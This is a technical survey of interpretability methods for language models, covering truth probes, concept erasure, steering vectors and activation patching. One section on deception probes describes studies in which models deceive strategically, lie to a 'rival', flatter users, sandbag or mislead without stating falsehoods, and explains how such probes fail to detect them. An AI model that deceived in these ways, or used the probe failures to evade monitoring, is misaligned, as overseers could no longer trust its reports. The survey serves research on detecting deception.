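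Adding negations to the training data would deal with this confound, but Levinstein and Herrmann think the problem is more general. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled, so they must leave out "France is hexagonal" and most claims about economics or ethics. Among settled statements, the true ones are also commonly believed, accepted by scientists and easy to check online. A probe that detected any of these properties would score nearly the same as one that detected truth.

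### Contrast-consistent search

Labels are also unavailable for questions that people can't answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation must have opposite truth values.

For each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the researcher writes one version that ends in "Yes", x⁺, and one that ends in "No", x⁻. They record the model's activations on both. They then subtract the average "Yes" activations from each "Yes" example and the average "No" activations from each "No" example, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. Finally, they fit a linear probe p to minimise the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

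L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. Two outputs of 0.5 give a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and outputs of 1 and 0 give zero.

This formula doesn't use the correct answers, so the method needs no labels. But outputs of 0 and 1 also give a loss of zero, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction is "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test set, so a CCS probe can't score below 50%. They also describe a way to identify the "true" end without labels, by using conjunctions.

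Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. In another test, the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models' accuracy, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS probes on the same model were still 83.8% accurate. This was an encouraging sign that a probe could recover a correct answer when the model's output was wrong.

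### What else satisfies the loss

Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30B with simple statements and their negations. The probes achieved a low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for statements without "not" and 0.035 for statements with it. The probe had learned to detect negation, which gives a low loss because each pair contains exactly one negated statement.

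The design of these probes may be partly to blame, because they had a hidden layer of 100 units, whereas Burns and colleagues used a linear probe. Once the averages are removed, any linear score has the same mean for both kinds of statement, so separating them would be much harder with a linear probe. However, Levinstein and Herrmann say they tried a variety of methods, and accuracy never rose far above chance.

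Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss itself doesn't favour knowledge. Take any property h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let the probe output p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0 + 0 = 0

so this probe has the lowest possible loss, whatever h is. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. That depends on which directions the activations contain and which of them are most prominent.

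Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They asked whether film reviews were positive or negative and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS did no better than chance on the reviews, but many of its probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data also picked out the word.

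A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, who "thinks it is positive" or "thinks it is negative". The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice. A further experiment avoids this objection by leaving Alice's opinion out of the final question. This time, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer, while the other methods mostly stayed accurate.

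CCS also agreed with principal component analysis (PCA) more often than their accuracies alone would predict. PCA finds the directions along which data vary most and does not use consistency, so CCS probably succeeds more because of the paired prompts than because of its loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, and CCS then finds the next most prominent, which may not be knowledge.

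Adding more rules of logic to the loss would probably not be enough to isolate truth. A language model is likely to represent what various people believe, since this helps it predict what they write. Those beliefs are also roughly consistent, so a probe could satisfy the extra rules by finding them.

### Four things a probe may have found

A probe that scores well on true and false statements may be detecting whether a statement is true, whether people would commonly say it is true, how likely the text is, or some feature of the dataset. The statements below separate these possibilities. The last column uses the absence of "not" as an example of a dataset feature.

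| Statement | True | Commonly held true | Likely ending | No "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan. | No | No | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in France. | No | No | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in Japan. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Humans use only a tenth of their brains. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

After "The city of Paris is not in", a language model still tends to assign a high probability to "France", so the false statement "Paris is not in France" has a likely ending. Marks and Tegmark (2023) used this in their reply to the critics in *The Geometry of Truth*. Truth and text probability had a correlation of 0.85 in their affirmative statements about cities, but −0.63 in the negated versions and −0.89 in negated statements about Spanish words.

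Marks and Tegmark trained truth probes on one kind of statement and tested them on others, using models from Meta's LLaMA-2 family. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were over 95% accurate on translations of Spanish words. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data improved accuracy on negated statements about Spanish. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text. These identified true statements well where likelihood and truth were correlated, but did worse than chance on some datasets where the two diverged. The truth probes' accuracy is therefore hard to explain by likelihood alone, and the transfer from numbers to Spanish makes it unlikely that they relied on a feature of a single dataset.

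They acknowledge that they could not rule out common belief as an explanation. They had deliberately chosen simple, uncontroversial statements, so their data had no cases like the last row of the table. Farquhar and colleagues tested unsupervised probes on questions that invite common misconceptions. On Chinchilla, the probes did poorly with an ordinary prompt. They did better when the prompt asked for literal answers free of common myths, whether or not it attributed those answers to a professor. A detector of the model's own knowledge should not depend so much on the prompt, although the prompt might also change what the model works out.

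Marks and Tegmark also found that truth didn't always lie along the same direction. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements about cities separated in one direction and their negations in the opposite direction. The two directions were perpendicular in later layers and finally lined up. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace, which accounts for all three arrangements. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activations are then roughly

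h = m + t·g + t·s·q

where m is an average, g is a general truth direction and q is a direction whose meaning reverses under negation. Affirmative statements separate along g + q and negated ones along g − q. A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds g + q, and if g and q are perpendicular, its ability to separate negated statements depends on

(g + q)·(g − q) = |g|² − |q|²

If q is longer than g, this is negative and the probe gets negated statements backwards. If they are equally long, the probe is useless on negations, and if g is longer, it works. The first case would produce the below-chance scores that Levinstein and Herrmann found.

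The remedy is to train on both affirmative and negated statements. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) describes a procedure that fits one direction to truth and another to whether the statement is negated, then combines a statement's positions along the two. In a balanced sample, the contribution of q averages out, leaving g. Researchers could correct for negation because they already knew it caused trouble. Other properties might also reverse the direction, and a probe would need training examples that vary each of them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also argue that existing probes rest on flawed assumptions, and they propose one with more than two classes.

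### When a pattern counts as a belief

Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly might not reveal what a model believes. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them, and he buys shares according to his own predictions. They later proposed four conditions for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). A pattern can meet each condition to varying degrees.

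Accuracy requires the decoded answers to be mostly right on matters where the model ought to have true beliefs. Azaria and Mitchell's probes met this condition on their original statements, and CCS met it on many of its datasets. The negation tests showed that the condition is too easy to meet when the dataset is narrow.

A coherent probe's answers should be logically consistent and shouldn't change when a statement is reworded. The probe should give the same answer for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and it should handle two statements joined by "and". The Azaria and Mitchell probes fail on statements containing "not". CCS trains for one kind of coherence, in which the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one. But the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it isn't also sum to one,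 so coherence can't single out truth.

Herrmann and Levinstein use "uniformity" to mean that one way of decoding should work across subjects. The condition fails if the direction flips from one subject to another, even if each subject has a good direction of its own. The smaller LLaMA-2 models do badly on uniformity, and the largest does better. Herrmann and Levinstein present it as a practical requirement, since a pattern that had to be found again for every subject would help little in learning what a model believes about new subjects.

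To count as using the pattern, the model must draw on it as it would on a belief. Marks and Tegmark tested this by adding a probe's direction to the activations of false statements, subtracting it from those of true ones, and checking whether the model changed its answer. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete switch). In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction computed from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 on false statements and 0.97 on true ones. The logistic regression direction from the same data classified statements about as well but scored only 0.33 and 0.52. Two probes can therefore be similarly accurate while their directions differ greatly in how much they affect the model's answers.

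This is good evidence of use, with two reservations. First, the direction for likely text, also a difference of means, scored 0.70 and 0.54, although it was a poor guide to truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it got these scores because they tested affirmative statements about Spanish words, for which truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95. Second, the model's task was to label statements as true or false, so the truth direction might matter only when someone asks about truth. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a better test, in which a model advises someone who is going out in the rain. If an experimenter makes "umbrellas help keep people dry" register as false, the model should stop recommending an umbrella.

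By these standards, Marks and Tegmark's directions in the largest model have a much better claim to represent truth than the earlier probes, but no one has shown that the model uses them across a wide range of tasks. The failures of particular probes don't show that language models lack beliefs. Simon Goldstein and Levinstein, one of the probes' main critics, argue that language models have robust internal representations of the world, but leave open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that full beliefs and desires would require (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*).

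### Recent truth and deception probes

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why a network trained to predict text would separate true statements from false ones. They trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones, so recognising that a passage was false helped to predict what followed. The network first memorised individual facts and only much later came to separate true from false linearly. Experiments on pretrained models supported this explanation.

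If truth directions arise this way, they may partly reflect the kind of source a text comes from. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) starts from the related hypothesis that models infer a character behind the text and that behaviour carries over between situations through such characters.

Many recent probes aim to detect deception by the model itself. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on new cases of strategic deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how a probe can go wrong in such settings. A model holds a secret bit, 0 or 1, and has to tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true answer and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these cases could learn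 either one. Such probes learned the prescribed answer, so their AUROC with rivals was near zero, where 0.5 is chance.

Probes trained on both kinds of case recovered the secret bit with an AUROC of 1.000 at the final layer, even for a model that lied to the rival every time. This is evidence against concluding that the model had come to believe its own lie, as someone who took the name "truth probe" at face value might have done. The paper claims only that the truth remained decodable, not that the model believed or used it.

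*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested transfer more broadly, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes for five types of truth worked well on one another's data but transferred to only some existing honesty tests. Probes trained on sycophancy (false answers that please the user) did not transfer to the five types. Probes trained on lies in settings that reverse the usual expectation of honesty also failed to transfer, scoring about 0.28. Sycophancy was closer to the other types in base models, which have learned only to predict text, than in chat models. Later training therefore seems to change how these directions relate to each other.

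A probe can transfer poorly even when a shared direction exists. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, restricted deception probes to a few principal components of the training activations. With the right components, the probes did almost as well on three new datasets as probes trained directly on those datasets. A language model could identify some of these components by reading the examples that activated each one most and least. Selecting components this way closed 78% of the gap on a dataset about insider trading, but only 25% on one about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The directions that ordinary probes relied on most seemed to encode surface features of the training data.

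Prompt length is one such feature. In the data for *Rift* (2026), prompts for lies averaged 72.9 tokens and honest prompts 42.8, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting long prompts. When the experimenters padded the honest prompts to the same length, probes still transferred between languages, but transfer between model families became more fragile. Even rewording can be a problem. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) claims in its subtitle that truthfulness representations "rely on superficial resemblance".

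Even a perfect truth probe would miss deception that involves no false statements. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive in this way, by giving misleading answers.

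## Erasing or adding a direction to test whether it is used

An experimenter can test whether a network uses the information that a probe finds by changing the activations and observing the network's behaviour. According to *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025), a system can exploit the information in one of its states if its behaviour can depend on that state in a way that fits the content. For example, someone who navigates by a map of Toronto exploits its information about the streets, while someone who can only use it to soak up spilled milk does not. Almost any damage to a network changes its output somehow, so the experimenter has to check that the change is the one expected from the supposed content.

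### Erasing a direction

Let u be a direction of length one. To erase it, the experimenter subtracts from the activations h their component along u:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

Every input then has position zero along u, so no later layer can tell inputs apart by it. In the toy network, where h = (a + b, a − b), the direction for b is u = (1, −1)/√2, and the position along it is

h·u = ((a + b) − (a − b))/√2 = √2 b

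The component to subtract is therefore (b, −b), which leaves

h′ = (a + b − b, a − b + b) = (a, a)

The output is half the sum of the two activations, (a + a)/2 = a, as before. The hidden layer no longer carries any information about b, and the network still does its task perfectly, so it was not using b. Erasing the direction for a, (1, 1)/√2, instead leaves (b, −b), and the output is zero on every input.

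Trained networks are harder to edit cleanly, because erasing the direction that a probe reads can leave some of the information behind. Suppose a layer has two activations

h = (s + n, n)

where s is the signal of interest and n is unrelated noise, both averaging zero. The best decoder is (1, −1), because subtracting the second activation from the first cancels the noise and leaves s. But erasing that direction gives (n + s/2, n + s/2). Half the signal is still there, mixed with noise, and a new probe could use it to predict s better than chance.

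The obvious remedy is to repeat the procedure. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier, erases the directions it uses, trains another on what remains, and continues until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common label. They developed it to remove gender from word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. An MLP with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, as they expected, because INLP only blocks linear classifiers.

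Repetition also destroys other information. In the two-activation example, a second round would erase (1, 1) and leave (0, 0). That would remove what the experimenter considers noise, but the network might need it.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP in *Amnesic Probing* to test whether BERT relies on grammatical properties to predict words. They erased one property at a time from the activations that feed BERT's word-prediction layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. In the main experiment, the input included the word to be predicted, and BERT got about 94% right before they erased anything.

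Removing hundreds of directions would harm a network whatever they encoded. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Words right after removal (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
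| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe found phrase boundaries far more often than chance, yet erasing them did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with the damage from erasure. This is the clearest early evidence that a decodable property can be unused, although it holds only for that point in the network and that task. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT might use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. And when BERT had to guess a hidden word, erasing phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, slightly more than random removal did.

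The result for coarse parts of speech is convincing, because removing random directions lowered BERT's accuracy by only a few points. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker, because BERT's activations have 768 dimensions and it can do very little after losing any 738 of them. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased labels back as extra inputs and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had removed other information as well.

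Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. This time random removal did more damage than INLP for two of them. After INLP erased fine parts of speech, BERT still predicted 14.6% of words correctly, compared with 4.9% after random removal. By the method's own standard, this result gave no evidence that BERT used fine parts of speech.

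They then tried mean projection, which erases the differences between class averages and needs only one direction per class. Removing 45 directions this way cut accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4%, while removing 45 random ones left it at 93.9%. BERT therefore seems to use fine-grained part-of-speech information, but much less than the original experiment suggested.

### Blocking every linear reader

We can't know in advance how many directions INLP will need to remove. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact condition for stopping, which is that every class has the same average activations. No linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if this condition holds.

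One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. A linear classifier's average output for a class is its output at the class's average activations. With a convex loss such as cross-entropy, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at that average output. If all the classes have the same average activations, they also have the same average output, so a classifier that always gave that output would do no worse.

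Many edits satisfy the condition. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance they move. For a property with two values, it comes to

h′ = h − d · w·(h − m)/(w·d), with w = Σ⁻¹d

where m is the average activation vector, d is the difference of means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each activation varies and how it varies with the others. LEACE reads how much of the property is present along one direction, w, and subtracts it along another, d. In the two-activation example, w is the decoder (1, −1) and d points along (1, 0), so LEACE subtracts exactly s from the first activation and touches nothing else.

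| Edit to (s + n, n) | Result | Can a linear reader still predict s? |
|---|---|---|
| Erase (1, −1) | (n + s/2, n + s/2) | Partly |
| Erase (1, −1), then (1, 1) | (0, 0) | No |
| Erase (1, 0), the difference of means | (0, n) | No |
| LEACE | (n, n) | No |

The choice of eraser can change the layer at which a property appears to matter most. Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing for coarse parts of speech at each layer of BERT. INLP removed 360 dimensions without fully erasing the property, and had its largest effect at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 11.

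LEACE does so little damage that it can also be applied at every layer in turn. Erasing part-of-speech information this way raised LLaMA 7B's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. This is strong evidence that the model relies on parts of speech, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret. Pythia 12B's error rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Losing parts of speech should not make a model worse than one that ignores context, so the edits had probably also pushed it into states that its later layers could not handle.

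LEACE's guarantee covers only linear readers. The later layers of a network are nonlinear and might recover what LEACE leaves. The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender could be unreadable across all professions and still readable among nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes erasure over a whole dataset from erasure within each group. If behaviour doesn't change after erasure, the network may not use the property, or it may use a form of it that survived.

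### Adding a direction

Erasure predicts only that the network will lose something. Adding a direction allows a more specific prediction, because the experimenter can say in advance which way the output should move:

h′ = h + λv

Here v is a direction and λ sets how much of it is added. In the toy network, adding λ(1, 1) raises the output by λ. Adding λ(1, −1) changes the output by (λ − λ)/2 = 0, although it would greatly change the reading of a probe for b.

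Adding a direction to a model's activations to control its behaviour is called steering. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that steering vectors can change a model's honesty, harmlessness and readiness to refuse requests, but that later work found them unreliable. A steering vector is usually computed by taking the mean activation over examples with the desired behaviour and subtracting the mean over examples without it. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the vector works best when the differences for individual examples point in roughly the same direction. When they point in very different directions, their average describes few of them well.

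Steering experiments need a random-direction control for the same reason erasure experiments do. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested steering on 617 held-out questions. A random direction and a direction at right angles to the learned one each changed the result by less than one percentage point, and only the learned direction had a statistically significant effect.

The strength of an edit also needs a control, since a large enough edit along almost any direction will change what a model writes. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much each edit changed the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences. They then compared directions at strengths that changed these predictions equally, so that no direction could appear more effective just because it disturbed the model more.

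### Reading directions and writing directions

Many experimenters steer a network with a probe's weights, assuming that a direction that is good for reading information is also good for changing it. Neuroscientists had already encountered the problem with this assumption. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warn that a classifier can give large weights to measurements that contain none of the signal. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut, they note, might remove the wrong tissue.

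In one of their examples, the activations are h = (s + n, n), where s is the signal and n is noise, such as a heartbeat that two sensors both pick up. The decoder (1, −1) gives the sensors weights of equal size, but only the first picks up the signal. The second is useful because it measures the noise, which the decoder subtracts. When s changes, h moves only along (1, 0).

Haufe and colleagues showed how to get from the decoder to the direction along which the signal moves the data, which they call its activation pattern. The pattern is proportional to the covariance matrix times the decoder's weights. If s has variance S and n has variance N, the calculation is

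Σw = [S + N, N; N, N] (1, −1) = (S + N − N, N − N) = (S, 0)

which points along (1, 0), as it should. In another of their examples, the two classes differ only in the first measurement, but the best classifier gives the second measurement twice as much weight. The covariance matrix within each class is [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15], and multiplying it by the weights (1, 2) gives (0.42, 0), so the formula again picks out the right measurement.

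In the toy network this distinction makes no difference. When a and b are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, b is both read and written along (1, −1). In a network with correlated activations it can decide the outcome of an experiment. Suppose a later neuron computes h₁ + h₂ = s + 2n. The signal affects this neuron, since raising s by λ raises the sum by λ. But adding λ times the decoder gives

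(s + n + λ) + (n − λ) = s + 2n

and the sum doesn't change at all. An experimenter who steered with the probe's weights would conclude, wrongly, that the neuron ignores s.

Reading and writing directions differ widely in language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared the weights of each of its 150 probes with that probe's activation pattern. The median cosine similarity was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The pattern was almost identical to the difference of means, with a similarity of 0.99. The pattern was also more stable than the weights when a probe was refitted on different subsets of the questions. The two least similar patterns typically had a similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.82 and 0.84 for the weights.

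This probably explains why Marks and Tegmark's difference of means changed a model's true-or-false answers much more than logistic regression did, although the two classified statements about equally well. Sadeghi and Becker tested the point more systematically with a series of directions running from a covariance-adjusted classifier to the difference of means. Directions nearer the difference of means worked better for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, however, a direction partway along the series steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means, though this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts for probing and steering matched.

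### Othello-GPT

Sometimes the problem is the property the probe looks for rather than its weights. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. The model never saw a board or the rules, but it learned to give high probability to legal moves. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, probes could tell from its activations whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or no disc, with an error rate of 1.7%.

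These probes were small MLPs, and linear probes did much worse. This raised a worry described by Goldstein and Levinstein: a powerful probe might learn the rules during its own training and compute the board from the list of moves in the activations, even if the model had no representation of the board.

Li and colleagues tested whether the model used its internal representation of the Othello board by editing that representation. They chose a square, adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output changed to a different disc there, and let the model continue. Its predictions shifted towards the moves legal on the edited board. This worked even for boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce, so the model could not have been relying on a memory of similar games. The experiment is good evidence of use because the rules of Othello determine exactly how each edit should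 change the legal moves.

In March 2023, Neel Nanda's post "Actually, Othello-GPT has a linear emergent world model" reported that linear probes worked well if the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", with "mine" meaning the colour of the player about to move. Until then, the model had seemed to store the board in a nonlinear form. The model predicts moves for both players in turn, and representing the board relative to the current player lets it apply the same rules to both.

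A little algebra shows why the first linear probes failed. For an occupied square, let c be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc belongs to the player about to move when the product

m = c·t

is +1. If the network stores m along some direction, then for black discs m is +1 on half the turns and −1 on the other half, and the same is true for white discs. If black and white discs are equally likely on either player's turn, both colours have the same average position along this direction, so by Belrose and colleagues' theorem no linear reader of m can predict the colour. An MLP can, because it can also read whose turn it is and compute c = m·t.

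Nanda also used vector arithmetic along the probe's direction to change a disc from "mine" to "yours" inside the model, and the model's moves changed to match. So Li and colleagues were right that the model used a representation of the board, but that representation was simpler than their labels had made it seem.

### Readable from the first checkpoint

Most steering experiments use fully trained models. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) asked when during training a direction becomes useful for steering. Xun used six Pythia language models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints between step 1,000 and step 143,000 of training. Each of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint was tested on four kinds of task.

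For each combination, Xun trained a logistic regression probe to predict the correct answer from the residual stream, then added the probe's direction, scaled to length one, at the same place. Xun measured success by how far the model's score for the correct answer rose above its score for the best alternative, compared with the effect of random directions of equal length.

The probes were almost perfect from the start, with AUROCs of at least 0.990 at step 1,000 in every model. The models' own answers improved much more slowly. In the largest model, the AUROC of the answer scores was 0.524 at step 1,000, close to chance, and reached 0.909 only at the end. Adding the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it made the correct answer less likely. It helped only once, in the largest model at step 8,000, and that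 effect was gone by step 16,000. About two of 48 results would pass Xun's threshold by chance, so this one positive result is weak evidence that adding the direction helps.

Xun concludes that models become readable long before they become steerable, and warns against inferring one from the other. The warning is sound, and the result should worry anyone who plans to control a model by pushing along a probe's direction. It is less clear that the models weren't using the information, because the null result covers only one kind of edit, along a probe's weights, at one site. Xun defends this edit as the most direct push along the direction the probe reads. That makes it the most direct way to change the probe's score, but its effects can cancel out in a network that uses the signal, as the example of s and n shows. Pushing along the difference of means would have been a fairer test.

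The size of the push also matters. In the largest model, the typical size of the activations' component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training. A push of length one was therefore about 26 times that typical size at first and less than half of it at the end. Xun reports that stronger pushes did no better, but doesn't give their strengths. Xun also divides the effect of the push by the size of this component, and takes the low ratio as a sign that the network uses the direction less and less. But the ratio would fall anyway, because the component grew while the push stayed the same. The experiment also couldn't have detected very small effects. No push of length one changed the answer score by more than 0.016, which is below the typical effect of a random direction in the two largest models (0.029 and 0.033).

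An edit at one site can also fail because the network holds the same information elsewhere. Attention layers may have copied it to other tokens, or later layers may compute it again from the input. The early probes may also not have found anything the models had learned. A probe that is nearly perfect when the model is close to chance could be detecting the wording of the prompt, as probes on ELMo's untrained layer did with parts of speech. The study has no untrained network for comparison.

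### Decodable but not expressed

A model's output can appropriately leave out what a probe finds, though in other cases the omission looks more like a failure. Palit and colleagues give the example of a report that quotes an abusive message and continues "The platform...". A model may detect the abuse and still predict a harmless word such as "removed".

Sadeghi and Becker asked three models questions about obscure facts and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. They sampled several answers to each question and separated the wrong answers that a model gave consistently from those that varied. Steering towards "unknown" made the models decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often when their wrong answers varied, but only 2 to 5 points more often when their wrong answers were consistent. Steering rarely produced a correct answer, even on questions that the model had answered correctly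 in another sample.

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested eight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 80 questions in which the evidence contradicts common sense, such as a story set in a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. In every model, a linear probe trained only on ordinary questions recovered the evidence-supported answer at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time, and larger models did no better.

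Whether a model's answers reflect the information depends partly on the form of the question. When Ding and Zhang asked one 7-billion-parameter model to choose between two labelled options, "A causes B" and "B causes A", it was right 98.8% of the time, compared with 26.3% when they asked a yes-or-no question about the same stories. So the model could use the information, but did not do so reliably on yes-or-no questions. The probe's accuracy also depended on wording, averaging only 67.2% when they trained it on one phrasing and tested it on another.

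To find the direction responsible, Ding and Zhang then paired each question with a version that swapped cause and effect, and erased the main direction in which the paired activations differed. The difference between the model's predictions for the two versions fell by 96.3%, while erasing a random direction had almost no effect. They conclude that the model uses this direction. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because they chose the direction that best separated the two versions, and erasing it would make the versions more alike whatever it encoded. LEACE, which removes all linear information about the answer, reduced the difference by only 21.6%, so most of the effect probably came from something else that differed between the versions.

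Moving the activations along this direction did not reliably change the model's yes-or-no answers. Replacing the whole hidden state at the last token with the state from a similar commonsense question corrected 57% of the model's wrong answers.

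## Swapping activations between inputs and matching a network to an algorithm

Ding and Zhang used activation patching when they replaced a model's hidden state with one from a different question. The new values in patching come from the network's own run on another input, so the experimenter doesn't have to decide how far to push the activations, as they would in steering. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for the technique, including interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation.

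### The procedure

Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use this example to explain how patching can show which component recalls the city:

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt (the source) and save the activations of one component, such as an attention head.
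2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt (the base), but replace that component's activations with the saved ones.
3. Let the later layers compute as usual, and compare the output with the ordinary answer.

If the model now answers "Paris", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is. The experimenter can count how often the answer changes, or measure the change in logits, the scores the model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different measures and different ways of altering the input could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

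Causal mediation analysis also uses patching, to measure how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular intermediate step. In the toy network, the output is half of h₁ + h₂. The base input a = 1, b = 1 gives hidden activations (2, 0) and output 1, and the source input a = −1, b = 1 gives (0, −2) and output −1. Copying only h₁ from the source into the base run gives (0, 0), and copying only h₂ gives (2, −2). The output is 0 in both cases, so each neuron carries half of the change from 1 to −1. In a nonlinear network, the shares need not add up to the whole change.

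### Causal abstraction

Patching a component can show that it matters without showing what it computes. To learn what it computes, the experimenter needs a hypothesis that predicts the result of each swap. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that the network first stores x + y at some location L and then adds z. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). With the source's intermediate sum, the hypothesized algorithm returns (4 + 5) + 3 = 12, so copying L from the source run into the base run should make the network output 12. If L held only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

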